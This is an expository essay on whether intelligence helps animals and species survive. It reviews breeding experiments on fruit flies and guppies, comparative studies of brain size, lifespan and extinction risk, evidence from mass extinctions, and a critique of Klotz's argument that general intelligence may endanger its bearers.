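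Cockroaches are a better example for the critics, but they can learn too. Researchers have trained them to salivate at a particular smell, as Pavlov trained dogs to salivate at a sound. They have also learned to use patterns on the surrounding walls to find a hidden cool spot on an uncomfortably hot floor. Still, nobody has seen a cockroach solve unfamiliar problems as well as a rat or a crow does, and cockroaches' resistance to insecticides comes mostly from evolution rather than learning.

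Cockroaches show that a species can flourish without much intelligence. But one example can't establish that intelligence is unrelated to survival, just as one healthy 95-year-old smoker can't establish that smoking is harmless. To find out whether larger-brained species tend to last longer, we would need to compare many species, including extinct ones.

### Which species is the most successful?

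People who call cockroaches more successful than humans rarely say how they are measuring success. The answer depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Who leads | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Number of individuals | Probably German cockroaches | There are about 8 billion people; nobody has counted the cockroaches, but one badly infested apartment can hold thousands |
| Total weight | Almost certainly humans | A person weighs as much as about 500,000 German cockroaches |
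| Range | Humans | Both live on six continents, but German cockroaches live only in buildings |
| Recovery from a 90 per cent loss | German cockroaches | They need months, and people would need more than a century |
| Age of the species | Humans | About 300,000 years, compared with about 2,100 |
| Number of species in the wider group | Cockroaches | About 4,500 species, compared with about 500 primates |

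Rats would also weigh less in total than humans unless there were more than about 160 of them for every person. Bacteria far outnumber cockroaches, rats and humans. None of these measures is the correct one, and a critic who picks the measure after picking the animal can make almost anything look successful.

Recovery and age are the measures most relevant to the critics' premise about survival, and in this comparison they favor different animals. A group that has lasted a long time can still die out. Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell note that trilobites, now all extinct, lasted for nearly 300 million years, about 140 million years longer than placental mammals have so far.

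Large numbers don't guarantee survival either. In the 1870s, Rocky Mountain locusts crossed the American plains in swarms that may have contained trillions of insects. They bred fast, ate almost any plant, and seemed impossible to get rid of. The last confirmed sighting of a live one was in 1902. The species probably died out because farmers had ploughed up the river valleys where it laid its eggs.

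## When does intelligence pay for the animal that has it?

Biologists have bred fruit flies and small fish so that they can compare animals of one species that differ mainly in brain size or learning speed. This is more useful than comparing rats with elephants, because that comparison cannot isolate the effect of intelligence. The results of these experiments are relevant to the critics' fifth premise, that intelligence spreads only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

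### What a brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body burns at rest, according to Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*. Gram for gram, the brain uses about twelve times as much energy as the rest of the body. In infants its share can reach 50 per cent. Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, write that an animal cannot temporarily cut its brain's energy use, as it can with many other organs.

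In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that our ancestors fuelled larger brains with energy saved by having smaller guts. Brain and gut tissue both burn a lot of energy, and an animal can manage with a smaller gut if its diet is rich and easy to digest. The hypothesis predicts that animals with large brains for their size will tend to have small guts. Later evidence is mixed. *Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019) cites comparisons of frogs and of African cichlid fish that fit the prediction. But Scientific American's *Expensive Organs* reports that comparisons of primates do not, which is a problem for a hypothesis about human ancestors.

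Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik later proposed a broader version, in which an animal can support a larger brain by taking in more energy or by using less for growth, reproduction or other functions. Aiello herself told National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that recent work shows a variety of possible trade-offs. The broader version fits more of the evidence, but it is harder to refute, because if the energy for a larger brain did not come from a smaller gut, it might have come from something else.

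Large brains also take a long time to grow. *Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) summarises earlier comparisons of primates in standard deviations, a measure of how much species typically differ. For each standard deviation of extra relative brain size, a species starts breeding 0.6 standard deviations later, its birth rate is 0.5 lower, and its maximum lifespan is only 0.2 higher.

An animal that depends on learning starts life incompetent, which the biologist Reuven Dukas described to The New York Times (2008) as another disadvantage of being smart. Young birds that have just left the nest must learn to find food and avoid predators, and until they do, they are more likely to starve or be killed.

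### Flies bred to learn

The biologist Tadeusz Kawecki asked in The New York Times, "If it's so great to be smart, why have most animals remained dumb?" Perhaps they lack the genetic variation that selection would need to make them smarter. Kawecki and Frederic Mery tested this idea on fruit flies.

In each generation, the researchers offered the flies two jellies, one orange and one pineapple. One contained quinine, which flies find bitter but cannot smell. Three hours later, the researchers replaced both with fresh jellies without quinine. Females that remembered the bad taste avoided that fruit and laid their eggs on the other, and the researchers bred the next generation only from those eggs. They switched which fruit was bitter each generation, so an inherited preference for orange would not have helped for long.

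The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but all the selected populations showed it within about two dozen generations. They learned faster than unselected flies and remembered for longer. They were also better at avoiding a smell that had been paired with violent shaking, so the improvement was not limited to fruit. The original flies therefore had enough genetic variation to evolve better learning, and something else had kept them from doing so.

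The more likely obstacle is that learning faster makes an animal worse at something else. In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported an experiment in which fly larvae competed for too little food. They put eggs from either a population selected for fast learning or an unselected one into a vial with eggs from a third strain, whose white eyes made the adults easy to recognise. Unselected flies made up about 80 per cent of the survivors in their vials, but the fast learners made up only about 55 per cent in theirs. Crosses between the selected populations ruled out inbreeding as the explanation.

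Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning ability and longevity* that the fast learners' lives were also 15 per cent shorter on average than those of unselected flies. Conversely, flies bred for long life were almost 40 per cent worse at learning when young. Kawecki doubts that the shorter lifespan matters much in nature, where flies hardly ever live long enough to show signs of ageing. He thinks the larvae's weakness in competition is much more important. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) supports this, because flies that evolved to cope with poor food became worse at learning.

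Fast learning may be less of a disadvantage in other species. *What are the costs of learning?* reports that parasitic wasps bred for fast learning lived as long as unselected wasps and were just as fertile. But when the researchers stopped selecting for learning, the wasps' learning ability gradually returned to its old level, which suggests that fast learning had some small disadvantage.

Kawecki suspects that each species evolves until the disadvantages of learning balance the benefits. The fly experiments fit this idea but measured only the disadvantages. To show that wild flies have reached this balance, someone would also have to measure how much a fly benefits outdoors from learning faster.

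### Guppies bred for bigger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues selected guppies directly for brain size. They started with three populations of 75 breeding pairs each. Since they could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, they let each pair breed first. They used the young of the pairs with the largest brains relative to body size to found one line, and the young of the pairs with the smallest to found another. After two generations of selection, the large-brained lines had brains about 9 per cent larger for their body size.

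In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) describe a test of learning in fish. They put a card with two symbols at one end of a tank and a card with four at the other, and always fed the fish beside the same number. They report that large-brained females were better at learning which card meant food. But the large-brained fish also had smaller guts, as the expensive-tissue hypothesis predicts, grew more slowly when young, and produced fewer offspring.

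Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the test measured learning ability. They suggested that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, or that large-brained fish needed more food and so got more practice. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that every fish had eaten, because it got no other food, and that the two kinds of female were equally keen to feed. They also found that large-brained males were faster to learn a maze that led to females. These replies answer both objections well, but a larger brain did not help with everything. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, researchers gave later generations a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and the two kinds of guppy did not differ in how they learned it.

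Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) next tested whether the larger brains would keep the fish alive, in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*. They put 800 guppies, half of them large-brained, in each of six artificial streams. After the fish had settled in, they added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to every stream.

| Guppies | Alive after 13 weeks with the predator |
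|---|---|
| Large-brained females | 50 per cent |
| Small-brained females | 44 per cent |
| Large-brained males | 38 per cent |
| Small-brained males | 40 per cent |

The difference between large-brained and small-brained males was too small to be meaningful. Large-brained males are more colourful, and the team suggests that this made them easier to see and cancelled any advantage of being smarter. Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it, which is risky. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues, 2015) found that large-brained females spent less time inspecting a model predator.

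The stream experiment did not capture some of the disadvantages of a large brain, because the researchers provided plenty of food and counted survivors rather than offspring. The large-brained females' survival was about 15 per cent higher in relative terms. Suppose, for simplicity, that every female alive at the end then breeds once. A drop of just over 13 per cent in the number of young per large-brained female would cancel the survival advantage.

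Without predators, the larger brain was a disadvantage even for survival. In the 2019 experiment, Kotrschal and colleagues kept guppies alone in tanks with almost unlimited food until they died. The small-brained fish lived for 1,274 days on average and the large-brained ones for 1,044, about 18 per cent less. The team suggests that a larger brain leaves less energy for maintaining the body. A larger brain can therefore lengthen or shorten a guppy's life, depending on whether it faces predators.

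These results come from one set of breeding lines, and wild guppies face hunger, disease and predators together. Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues (2022), in *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies*, still describe the evidence on how predation affects brain evolution as inconclusive.

### Do larger brains protect animals in the wild?

The best-known argument for the benefits of intelligence is the cognitive buffer hypothesis. The hypothesis is that large brains evolved mainly because they help animals work out responses to new problems, and that animals with large brains therefore have lower death rates. For example, when snow covers its usual food, a bird that tries unfamiliar things may find something else to eat.

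Much of the evidence comes from birds. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues reported that bird species with larger brains relative to their body size survived better when people introduced them outside their natural range. An introduced bird meets many problems that its ancestors never faced, so this is close to a direct test of the hypothesis. In 2007 Sol and other colleagues found that larger-brained birds also have lower death rates in their natural habitats. According to Kotrschal and colleagues, larger-brained species of mammals and reptiles are also more likely to establish themselves after an introduction, but larger-brained fish are not.

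Minias and Podlaszczuk tested whether larger-brained birds live longer, using 384 species from 23 orders. They accounted for body size, clutch size, latitude, the number of birds recorded, and whether the oldest known bird lived in captivity. Birds with larger brains for their size lived longer, but brain size explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in lifespan. The same paper gives 13 per cent for mammals in general and over 40 per cent for primates. All these figures are for a species' maximum lifespan, which is a poor measure of how many of its members die young.

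That gap matters because most of the known drawbacks of a large brain affect breeding. Suppose half the females of a monkey species survive long enough to breed, and those that do have 0.2 daughters a year for ten years. Each newborn female then leaves 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 daughter on average, and the population holds steady. Now suppose larger brains reduce births to 0.17 daughters a year and extend the breeding years to 11. The average falls to 0.94, so the population shrinks even though females breed for longer.

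Song and van Schaik think that better survival of the young fills this gap. In the made-up example, if 55 per cent of females survived to breed instead of 50, the average would rise to 1.03. To look for such an effect, they collected data on females from long-term studies of 18 wild primate species that people neither fed nor hunted. The young of larger-brained species take longer to grow up and so have more time to die, but more of them survived to breeding age. Survival was 0.77 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in relative brain size, compared with 0.47 for body weight.

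The advantage already appeared in the first year of life, when a young monkey can do little for itself. Song and van Schaik therefore suggest that the young benefit mainly from their parents' brains, because larger-brained parents are better at feeding them and keeping them away from danger. This care would also give the young time to learn while their mistakes do little harm.

Longer-lived mothers, rather than larger brains, could explain why the young of some primate species survive better. Young primates often die if they lose their mother, so selection favours mothers that stay alive, even if they breed more slowly as a result. Song and van Schaik found that a species' adult lifespan did not predict the survival of its young better than brain size did, but many of the lifespans came from captive animals, and 18 species is a small sample. They also note that larger brains are not associated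 with longer adult lives in whales and dolphins, and are associated with shorter ones in carnivores whose mothers get a lot of help with their young.

### What comparing species can show

Even if larger-brained species live longer, larger brains may not be the cause, because related species may have inherited both traits from one ancestor. Thirty parrot species with large brains and long lives might then be evidence of one evolutionary event rather than thirty. The studies of bird lifespan and primate survival both use family trees to correct for shared ancestry.

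It is harder to tell whether large brains or long lives came first. A long-lived animal has more years to use what it has learned, so long life may favour large brains. But Minias and Podlaszczuk report that brain size differs mostly between major groups of birds, whereas lifespan differs mostly between close relatives. This suggests that brain size diverged earlier, and so was not just a consequence of long life. Or something else may cause both. Robert Barton and Isabella Capellini found that brain size and lifespan in mammals were no longer related once they accounted for how long mothers carry and nurse their young.

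Comparisons between species can also hide the disadvantages of a large brain. A species with a rich food supply may have enough energy for both a large brain and a well-maintained body, while a species with a poor food supply has enough for neither. Species with larger brains will then tend to live longer, even if a larger brain would shorten the life of any given animal, as it did in guppies without predators.

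For the same reason, a comparison between species cannot show whether selection favours larger brains now. Suppose monkeys and mice have each reached the brain size that suits their way of life. The monkeys will live longer than the mice, but a mouse born with a slightly larger brain may leave fewer young than other mice. Breeding experiments can test such small changes within a species, though only under artificial conditions. Comparisons between species cover animals in their natural habitats but cannot isolate the effect of the brain. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it likely that larger brains often help animals survive, but they do not make it likely that a larger brain is generally an advantage.

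### When learning beats instinct

Organisms can cope with change without learning. Bacteria have no nervous system, yet they swim away from toxins and switch on genes to digest new foods. Many birds inherit the response of preparing to breed when the days get longer. This works because day length has always been a reliable sign of spring.

Learning is better when the right response differs from one generation to the next but stays the same for long enough within an animal's life. Suppose an animal chooses between two foods n times in its life, and only one of them is good at any moment. An animal with a fixed preference chooses correctly a share q of the time. A learner chooses whatever was good last time, which is still good a share p of the time. But it also pays a total cost of k good meals for its early mistakes and the upkeep of a larger brain. Learning then pays if

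n(p − q) > k.

The table uses a cost of 10 meals.

| Which food is good | n | q | p | Good meals with a fixed preference | Good meals for a learner, minus the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always the same one | 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 95 | 85 |
| Changes at random from meal to meal | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 40 |
| Changes between generations but rarely within a life | 100 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 50 | 85 |
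| The same, but the animal's life is short | 20 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 10 | 9 |

In the first case, genes can track the environment, so learning adds nothing. In the second, past experience doesn't help an animal predict the future. Learning is an advantage only in the third case, and the last row shows that even then a short-lived animal may lose more by it than it gains.

The orange and pineapple experiment created the third case, because the bitter fruit changed between generations but stayed the same from the lesson to the test a few hours later. In another experiment, Mery and Kawecki always bred from eggs laid on the same fruit, and the flies evolved an inherited preference for it, which is consistent with the first row.

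Some of these flies could also learn which fruit to prefer, because the other fruit had been bitter beforehand. Learning slowed the evolution of the inherited preference when the right fruit was orange, which the original flies already liked slightly more, and sped it up when the right fruit was pineapple. Kawecki suggests that flies with a mild liking for orange could learn to choose it nearly as often as flies with a strong liking, so selection had less of a difference to act on. Learning can therefore partly replace genetic change or speed it up.

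There is less evidence from the wild. Dukas expects learning to matter more for bees that visit many kinds of flower than for bees that specialise in one, since each kind has its own shape and season. The New York Times describes a study in which bumblebee colonies that learned quickly collected up to 40 per cent more nectar than slower ones. But *The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants survived longer in the wild if they had been slow to reverse something they had learned. Perhaps what they had learned usually stayed true, so abandoning it quickly was a mistake. The result is only a correlation, but it suggests that being quick at a laboratory task need not help an animal survive.

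Other animals, especially clever ones, can also make an environment unpredictable. Kawecki thinks that people trying to outsmart one another are in an arms race, like the one Wright described among male chimpanzees, and that this may help explain why humans came to depend so heavily on learning.

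## Do species with larger brains last longer?

Natural selection acts on differences between individuals of the same species, so it can favour a trait that makes the whole species easier to wipe out. Suppose two species of monkey live in the same forest. The cleverer species raises few young, and even when food is plentiful its numbers can grow by only 4 per cent a year, while the other's can grow by 15 per cent. In ordinary years crowding keeps both populations steady. Then hunters start shooting 8 per cent of each species every year. The faster breeders can replace their losses, because 1.15 × 0.92 is more than 1. The cleverer species' numbers are multiplied by 1.04 × 0.92, or 0.957, each year, so they halve about every 16 years. Yet before the hunters came, the cleverest members of that species may have left more young than the rest.

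Some of what protects a species belongs to the species as a whole rather than to its individual members. A species that lives across a continent can survive a flood or a disease that would wipe out a species confined to one valley. Jablonski treats geographic range as a property of the species, and related species tend to have ranges of similar size.

The critics' sixth premise is that species' survival is not correlated with intelligence. Testing this requires comparing many species, which biologists have done mainly for mammals, using relative brain size as a proxy for intelligence. Their results conflict even on whether a large brain helps or harms survival.

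### Large brains and slow breeding

Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) did the most careful study of living mammals, *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*. They collected data on 474 species from 21 orders and scored each species' extinction risk from 0 ("least concern") to 4 ("critically endangered"), using the Red List, the international register of threatened species. They then tested whether brain size affects this risk directly or only through other traits, such as the length of pregnancy.

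Their method, path analysis, tests a proposed chain of causes by checking for correlations that should be absent if the chain is right. If large brains endanger mammals only by slowing their breeding, then brain size should not correlate with risk among species that breed at the same rate. The team tested 36 such models and corrected for similarities between related species.

For a given body size, mammals with larger brains had longer pregnancies, weaned their young later and had smaller litters. Long pregnancies and late weaning were associated with a higher risk of extinction. In an analysis that included these traits and population density, brain size had no further effect on that risk.

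van der Bijl (2018), in *phylopath*, repeated a simplified version of the analysis to demonstrate some new software. It compared four models, with lower scores for a better fit:

| How brain size affects extinction risk | Score |
|---|---|
| Only through breeding | 61 |
| Through breeding and directly | 63 |
| Not at all | 283 |
| Only directly | 285 |

This used the same data, so it checks the calculation but is not independent evidence.

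The pattern held separately in carnivores, in hoofed mammals such as deer, and in primates. In primates, slow breeding did not fully explain the link between larger brains and higher risk. The pattern also held among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, as the example of the two monkeys would suggest. Among 40 species that were losing habitat but not being exploited, none of the traits predicted risk. Only 11 of those 40 were threatened, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

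Path analysis cannot always show which of two traits causes the other. Large brains may slow down breeding, or some mammals may have bred slowly for other reasons, and long pregnancies then gave their young time to grow large brains. In both cases, brain size would not help predict risk once we knew how slowly a species breeds, so the test cannot distinguish between them in a simple chain of three traits. The team assumed that brain size affects breeding because earlier research suggested it. If that assumption is wrong, large-brained mammals are still in more danger, but not because of their brains.

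The sample also covers only about a tenth of mammal species and includes too few bats and rodents. The result may not extend to other animals. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which large-brained birds were apparently at no greater risk. They suggest that in many birds other adults help the mother feed the young, so a large brain doesn't have to mean fewer offspring.

A newer study seems to strengthen the evidence that species with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction. Asanbe (2026), in *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria*, examined 314 species and eight kinds of threat, including farming, hunting, building and climate change. Brain mass was the most consistent predictor of which species were threatened, and its effect was strongest for climate change. Species with small ranges were also at greater risk from several threats,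 and slow-breeding species were at greater risk from farming and mining.

These results are weaker evidence about intelligence than they look. Asanbe used absolute brain mass, not brain size relative to the body, so big animals count as large-brained. Researchers usually correct for this by including body mass in the same model, but Asanbe discarded combinations of closely correlated traits, as brain mass and body mass are, so it is hard to know how much of the effect is due to body size. Asanbe also reported that heavier species were less at risk from farming, but then interpreted this as meaning they were more at risk. Finally, Asanbe counted a species as threatened by farming if its Red List entry mentioned farming, however mild the threat. Well-studied animals such as monkeys may count as threatened more often simply because their entries are longer.

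### The large mammals that died out

Between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, the world lost most of its largest land animals, including mammoths, ground sloths and giant marsupials. Researchers still argue about how much human hunters and a changing climate each contributed. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 50 of the lost species with 291 living ones.

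The survivors had larger brains than extinct species of the same body size, but how much larger depends on the comparison.

| What the comparison allows for | How much larger survivors' brains were |
|---|---|
| Body size | 83 per cent |
| Body size and taxonomic order | 53 per cent |
| Body size and the full family tree | 14 per cent |

The figure shrinks because related species tend to have similar brains and similar fates. Suppose one family has 12 species with brains of size 1, and another has 12 species of the same body size with brains of size 2. Ten of the small-brained species and two of the large-brained species die out. The survivors' brains are then 57 per cent larger on average than those of the extinct species, even though survivors and extinct species within each family had brains of the same size. The small-brained family might have lost more species for some other reason,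 such as living on a continent where no animal had learned to fear people.

Sloths, armadillos and their relatives had some of the smallest brains in the study for their body size, as did the marsupial order that includes kangaroos. These groups lived in South America and Australia, which lost an especially large share of their big animals. The heaviest extinct member of the sloth and anteater order weighed about 4.6 tonnes, while the heaviest living one in the data, the giant anteater, weighs about 24 kilograms.

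The 14 per cent figure is the safest guide to whether brain size itself mattered, though it may be too low. If ground sloths died out because they had small brains, a method that excludes differences between whole families also excludes part of the effect of brain size. Even this smaller difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding brain size also improved the team's predictions of which species survived, although body size mattered most.

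Eric Abelson found a similar pattern over a longer period in 224 species of fossil carnivores that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. According to UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, species with larger brains relative to their body size were much less likely to die out in any given period. Among the heaviest tenth of species, however, doubling the size of the brain made little difference.

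### Why the studies disagree

Abelson had earlier found the opposite in living mammals, according to Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to be endangered, and small mammals with large brains seemed to fare worst.

Body size alone can't explain the disagreement. Dembitzer and colleagues left out every mammal lighter than 1.4 kilograms, and so most mammal species. This could account for the different results if large brains help big animals and harm small ones, but among the fossil carnivores the smaller species were the ones that benefited.

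The studies also control for different things. A large brain may help animals cope with danger but also slow their breeding. If coping better lowered a species' risk of extinction by 3 percentage points and slower breeding raised it by 2, a study that compared only brains and survival would find that large brains lower the risk by 1 point. A study that also held breeding speed constant would find a reduction of 3 points. Dembitzer and colleagues made the simpler comparison, so their result already includes any harm from slow breeding. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues separated the two effects and found only the harm from slow breeding. Different controls could therefore change the size of the effect, but they do not explain why large brains were linked to survival in the past and are linked to a higher risk of extinction today.

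The type of threat could explain this. If the benefit of coping better fell from 3 points to zero, the same brain would raise the risk by 2 points. A deer that learns to avoid a small band of hunters with spears may survive, but learning doesn't help a monkey whose forest has become a plantation. Abelson similarly suggests that pressure from people now outweighs any advantage of a large brain.

Carnivores offer the best clue to why results differ between fossil and living species, because the same order has been studied in both periods. Larger brains were associated with survival in fossil carnivores but with higher extinction risk in living ones, so the difference is unlikely to come only from comparing different kinds of animal.

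People have changed the effects of other traits too. Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues (2023) report in *Selectivity of mass extinctions* that body size did not generally affect whether land mammals died out until the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages. *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades* divides the history of the dog family in North America into 17 intervals. The end of the Pleistocene, when the dire wolf and two others vanished from the continent, was the only time that large, purely meat-eating species were clearly more likely to disappear.

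The traits that put a species at risk can even depend on which human activity threatens it. *Threat Diversity Will Erode Mammalian Phylogenetic Diversity in the Near Future* cites evidence that hunting mostly endangers large primates, while farming mostly endangers primates that live in trees and eat little fruit.

One difficulty with this explanation is that the ice-age mammals also faced people, and hunting should have especially harmed slow breeders. There may have been too few hunters to cancel the benefits of a large brain, or climate change may have killed more of the animals than hunting did. None of these studies compared the two periods using the same method and the same measure of human pressure.

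The earlier extinctions may also distort the link between large brains and extinction risk today, because studies of living mammals include only species that survived. If giant ground sloths had survived, they would probably be endangered, since they were huge and most likely bred slowly. They would add small-brained species to the Red List and weaken that link.

The evidence on mammals supports the critics if they mean only that a larger brain does not reliably protect a species. It does not support the claim that brains have nothing to do with survival, since a larger brain was probably an advantage to a carnivore species over most of the past 40 million years.

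### What got species through mass extinctions

Animals have gone through five mass extinctions, in which a large share of all species died out in a geologically short time. Palaeontologists call the losses between these events background extinction.

The best-established protection against background extinction is a wide geographic range. Payne and colleagues report that it makes much less difference in mass extinctions, presumably because a worldwide disaster leaves fewer refuges. But *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions* finds that even then, groups of clams and snails with narrow ranges died out more often than those with wide ones.

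Jablonski adds that the range of a whole clade can affect its survival when the ranges of its individual species do not. For example, one genus of snails might consist of a single species found in every ocean, and another of six species that each live along a different coast. In ordinary times, the widespread species is the least likely of the seven to go extinct. In a mass extinction, both genera may be equally likely to survive, because each has members in many places.

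Many traits that help in ordinary times make no detectable difference in a mass extinction. The palaeontologist David Raup emphasized this in his 1991 book *Extinction: Bad Genes or Bad Luck?*, which distinguished three kinds of extinction. In a "field of bullets", species die at random, while in a "fair game", the better-adapted species survive. Raup thought the most important kind was "wanton extinction", in which some traits protect a species even though they didn't evolve to deal with the disaster. For example, a mammal that dug burrows to hide from predators might survive a firestorm that killed better runners.

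Chance can destroy a thriving population. In a long-running experiment on *E. coli*, one lineage evolved the ability to eat citrate and lived for thousands of generations beside another that could not, until the second lineage died out. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* suggests that a rare accident killed it, such as soap left in a flask. But extinctions in the fossil record seldom look random. *Identifying the most surprising victims of mass extinction events* notes that losses in mass extinctions often depend strongly on how and where species lived. Species were unlucky mostly in which disaster they faced, since each one favoured different traits.

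The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago ended the Cretaceous period and killed about three-quarters of all species, including every dinosaur except some birds. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) reviews research linking survival to traits such as a small body, a varied diet, and a life in burrows or water. When plants stop growing, an animal has a better chance if it needs little food, can eat seeds or insects, and has somewhere to hide.

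These rules have exceptions. Payne and colleagues report that larger fish, lizards and snakes were more likely to die out, but size made no difference to the risk for clams and snails. In the still larger extinction 252 million years ago, sea animals with heavy shells and simple breathing and circulatory systems suffered most, probably because the water became warmer, more acidic and poorer in oxygen. But after the asteroid impact, the animals thought to be most sensitive to acidic water survived better than others.

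In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, Ornella Bertrand and colleagues (2022) scanned mammal skulls from roughly the first ten million years after the extinction. They found that relative brain size fell at first because bodies grew faster than brains. Brains caught up only later, probably as competition increased. This shows that the first opportunities after the extinction went to mammals that grew bigger rather than cleverer, but it does not show directly whether brain size affected which mammals survived the impact itself.

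Birds may be different. In *Bird neurocranial and body mass evolution across the end-Cretaceous mass extinction* (2021), Christopher Torres and colleagues described a nearly complete skull of *Ichthyornis*, a toothed seabird that lived about 70 million years ago and whose lineage died out. Living birds have larger forebrains than *Ichthyornis* did, and differently shaped brains. The team suggests that these differences, and the better senses that may have come with them, could help explain why the ancestors of living birds survived when other dinosaurs did not. They found no sign that those ancestors were unusually small. The argument relies on very few skulls, and the surviving birds may have shared some other advantage, such as their diet or nesting sites.

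The evidence from mass extinctions does not support the idea that intelligence helps species survive, but it has hardly tested that idea. The large studies that Payne and colleagues review compare geographic range, body size, diet, breathing and shells, mostly in marine animals. Brain size is not among the traits they list, and animals such as clams would be a poor test of its effect. Klotz thinks it telling that intelligence is missing from palaeontologists' lists of what helped species survive the asteroid, but it would be telling only if they had looked for an effect and found none.

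### Does general intelligence endanger the species that has it?

Klotz uses this evidence in a broader argument, published in August 2026, that the value of general intelligence is unproven. He defines general intelligence as the ability to deal flexibly with problems of almost every kind, which among living animals only humans have to a high degree. The argument has five steps.

1. The fairest measure of biological success is how long a lineage lasts, because it is not biased toward things that humans happen to do well.
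2. The longest-lasting lineages have no general intelligence. Cyanobacteria, which are bacteria that photosynthesise, go back about three billion years and horseshoe crabs about 450 million, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for only 300,000.
3. Intelligence has not helped species through mass extinctions.
4. General intelligence is the only survival strategy that creates threats to the existence of the species using it, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases.
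5. Its long-term survival value is therefore uncertain, and may be negative.

Nearly every step of Klotz's argument is weaker than it appears from the list alone, though he acknowledges several of the objections below and does not claim that humanity is doomed.

#### Living fossils

People call horseshoe crabs living fossils because they look much like relatives that lived hundreds of millions of years ago. As with cockroaches, the group and its body plan are that old, but no single species is. Coelacanths, another example, are large fish that scientists knew only from fossils until a fisherman caught one in 1938. But the living species belong to a genus with no known fossils, and they differ from their ancient relatives in size and in parts of the skeleton.

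Organisms can change in other ways while keeping a similar shape. Fossils of soft-bodied microbes reveal even less than skeletons do, since two bacteria can look identical and live in different ways. Klotz points to sulphur bacteria whose appearance has barely changed in 2.3 billion years, but we can't tell from their appearance how often their chemistry changed or how many species appeared and went extinct.

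Choosing examples because they lasted creates another problem. Suppose 1,000 groups of animals each have an even chance of dying out every 40 million years. After 400 million years about one will be left, even if it was no tougher than the rest. Someone might then credit its survival to its simple habits, although the other 999 groups had simple habits too. Klotz admits that this survivorship bias affects his comparison, but replies that some unintelligent lineages have lasted and no generally intelligent one has. We would expect that whether or not intelligence shortens a lineage's life, because there have been millions of unintelligent lineages and only one generally intelligent species, which is still young.

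Great age is still some evidence of toughness. *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* models each genus as having a fixed toughness, with luck adding to it or subtracting from it at every extinction. Fragile genera tend to go extinct early, so the old ones that remain are tougher on average. The model accurately predicts the survival of real fossil genera of different ages. Horseshoe crabs are therefore probably tough as well as lucky. This shows that a lineage can last without general intelligence, but not that general intelligence would have made horseshoe crabs less likely to last.

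#### Other organisms that harm themselves

Traits other than general intelligence can also endanger their bearers, so Klotz's most original claim, that only general intelligence does so, is false if taken literally. Cheating bacteria can destroy the population they live in, and in models evolution can drive a whole species extinct. A population can also harm itself without evolving. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. With no predators, they multiplied to about 6,000 by 1963 and stripped the island of the lichen they needed in winter. After one hard winter only 42 were left, nearly all of them female, and the herd later died out.

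Cyanobacteria, the first of Klotz's success stories, have no nerve cells, yet they may have caused a global disaster that threatened their own survival. They release oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them when it began to build up in the air more than two billion years ago. Some geologists think the oxygen also destroyed methane that had kept the planet warm, and so helped to freeze most of the Earth.

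Klotz's claim is much more plausible if it is limited to humans. People can cause worldwide damage within days, and in several different ways. The reindeer destroyed themselves on one island, while others elsewhere were unaffected, and cyanobacteria took millions of years to change the air, which gave many organisms time to adapt. A wide geographic range is the best-known protection against extinction, but it protects less well against a disease spread by air travel.

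Intelligence has also given people some of the traits that helped other species survive. People live on every continent, eat almost anything, store food for years and can build shelters underground. A war or disease that killed 99.9 per cent of humanity would still leave about 8 million people. It is uncertain whether any of the dangers on Klotz's list could kill the rest, and the answer may differ from one danger to another.

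So far, human intelligence has been more dangerous to other species than to ours. This may have begun long before farming. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* finds that large carnivores died out faster as the brains of our ancestors and their relatives grew. Forests were shrinking at the same time, and the study cannot separate the two possible causes. The link between large brains and extinction risk in living mammals fits the same pattern. Klotz cites Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues as evidence that intelligence may harm a species, but the animals in their study are in danger mostly because of what people do to them, not because their own intelligence threatens them in the way Klotz thinks ours threatens us.

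#### A very short record

Klotz is right that 300,000 years is too short to show that general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run. The period that matters for his argument is even shorter, because people have been able to threaten their whole species only since about 1945, if they can at all.

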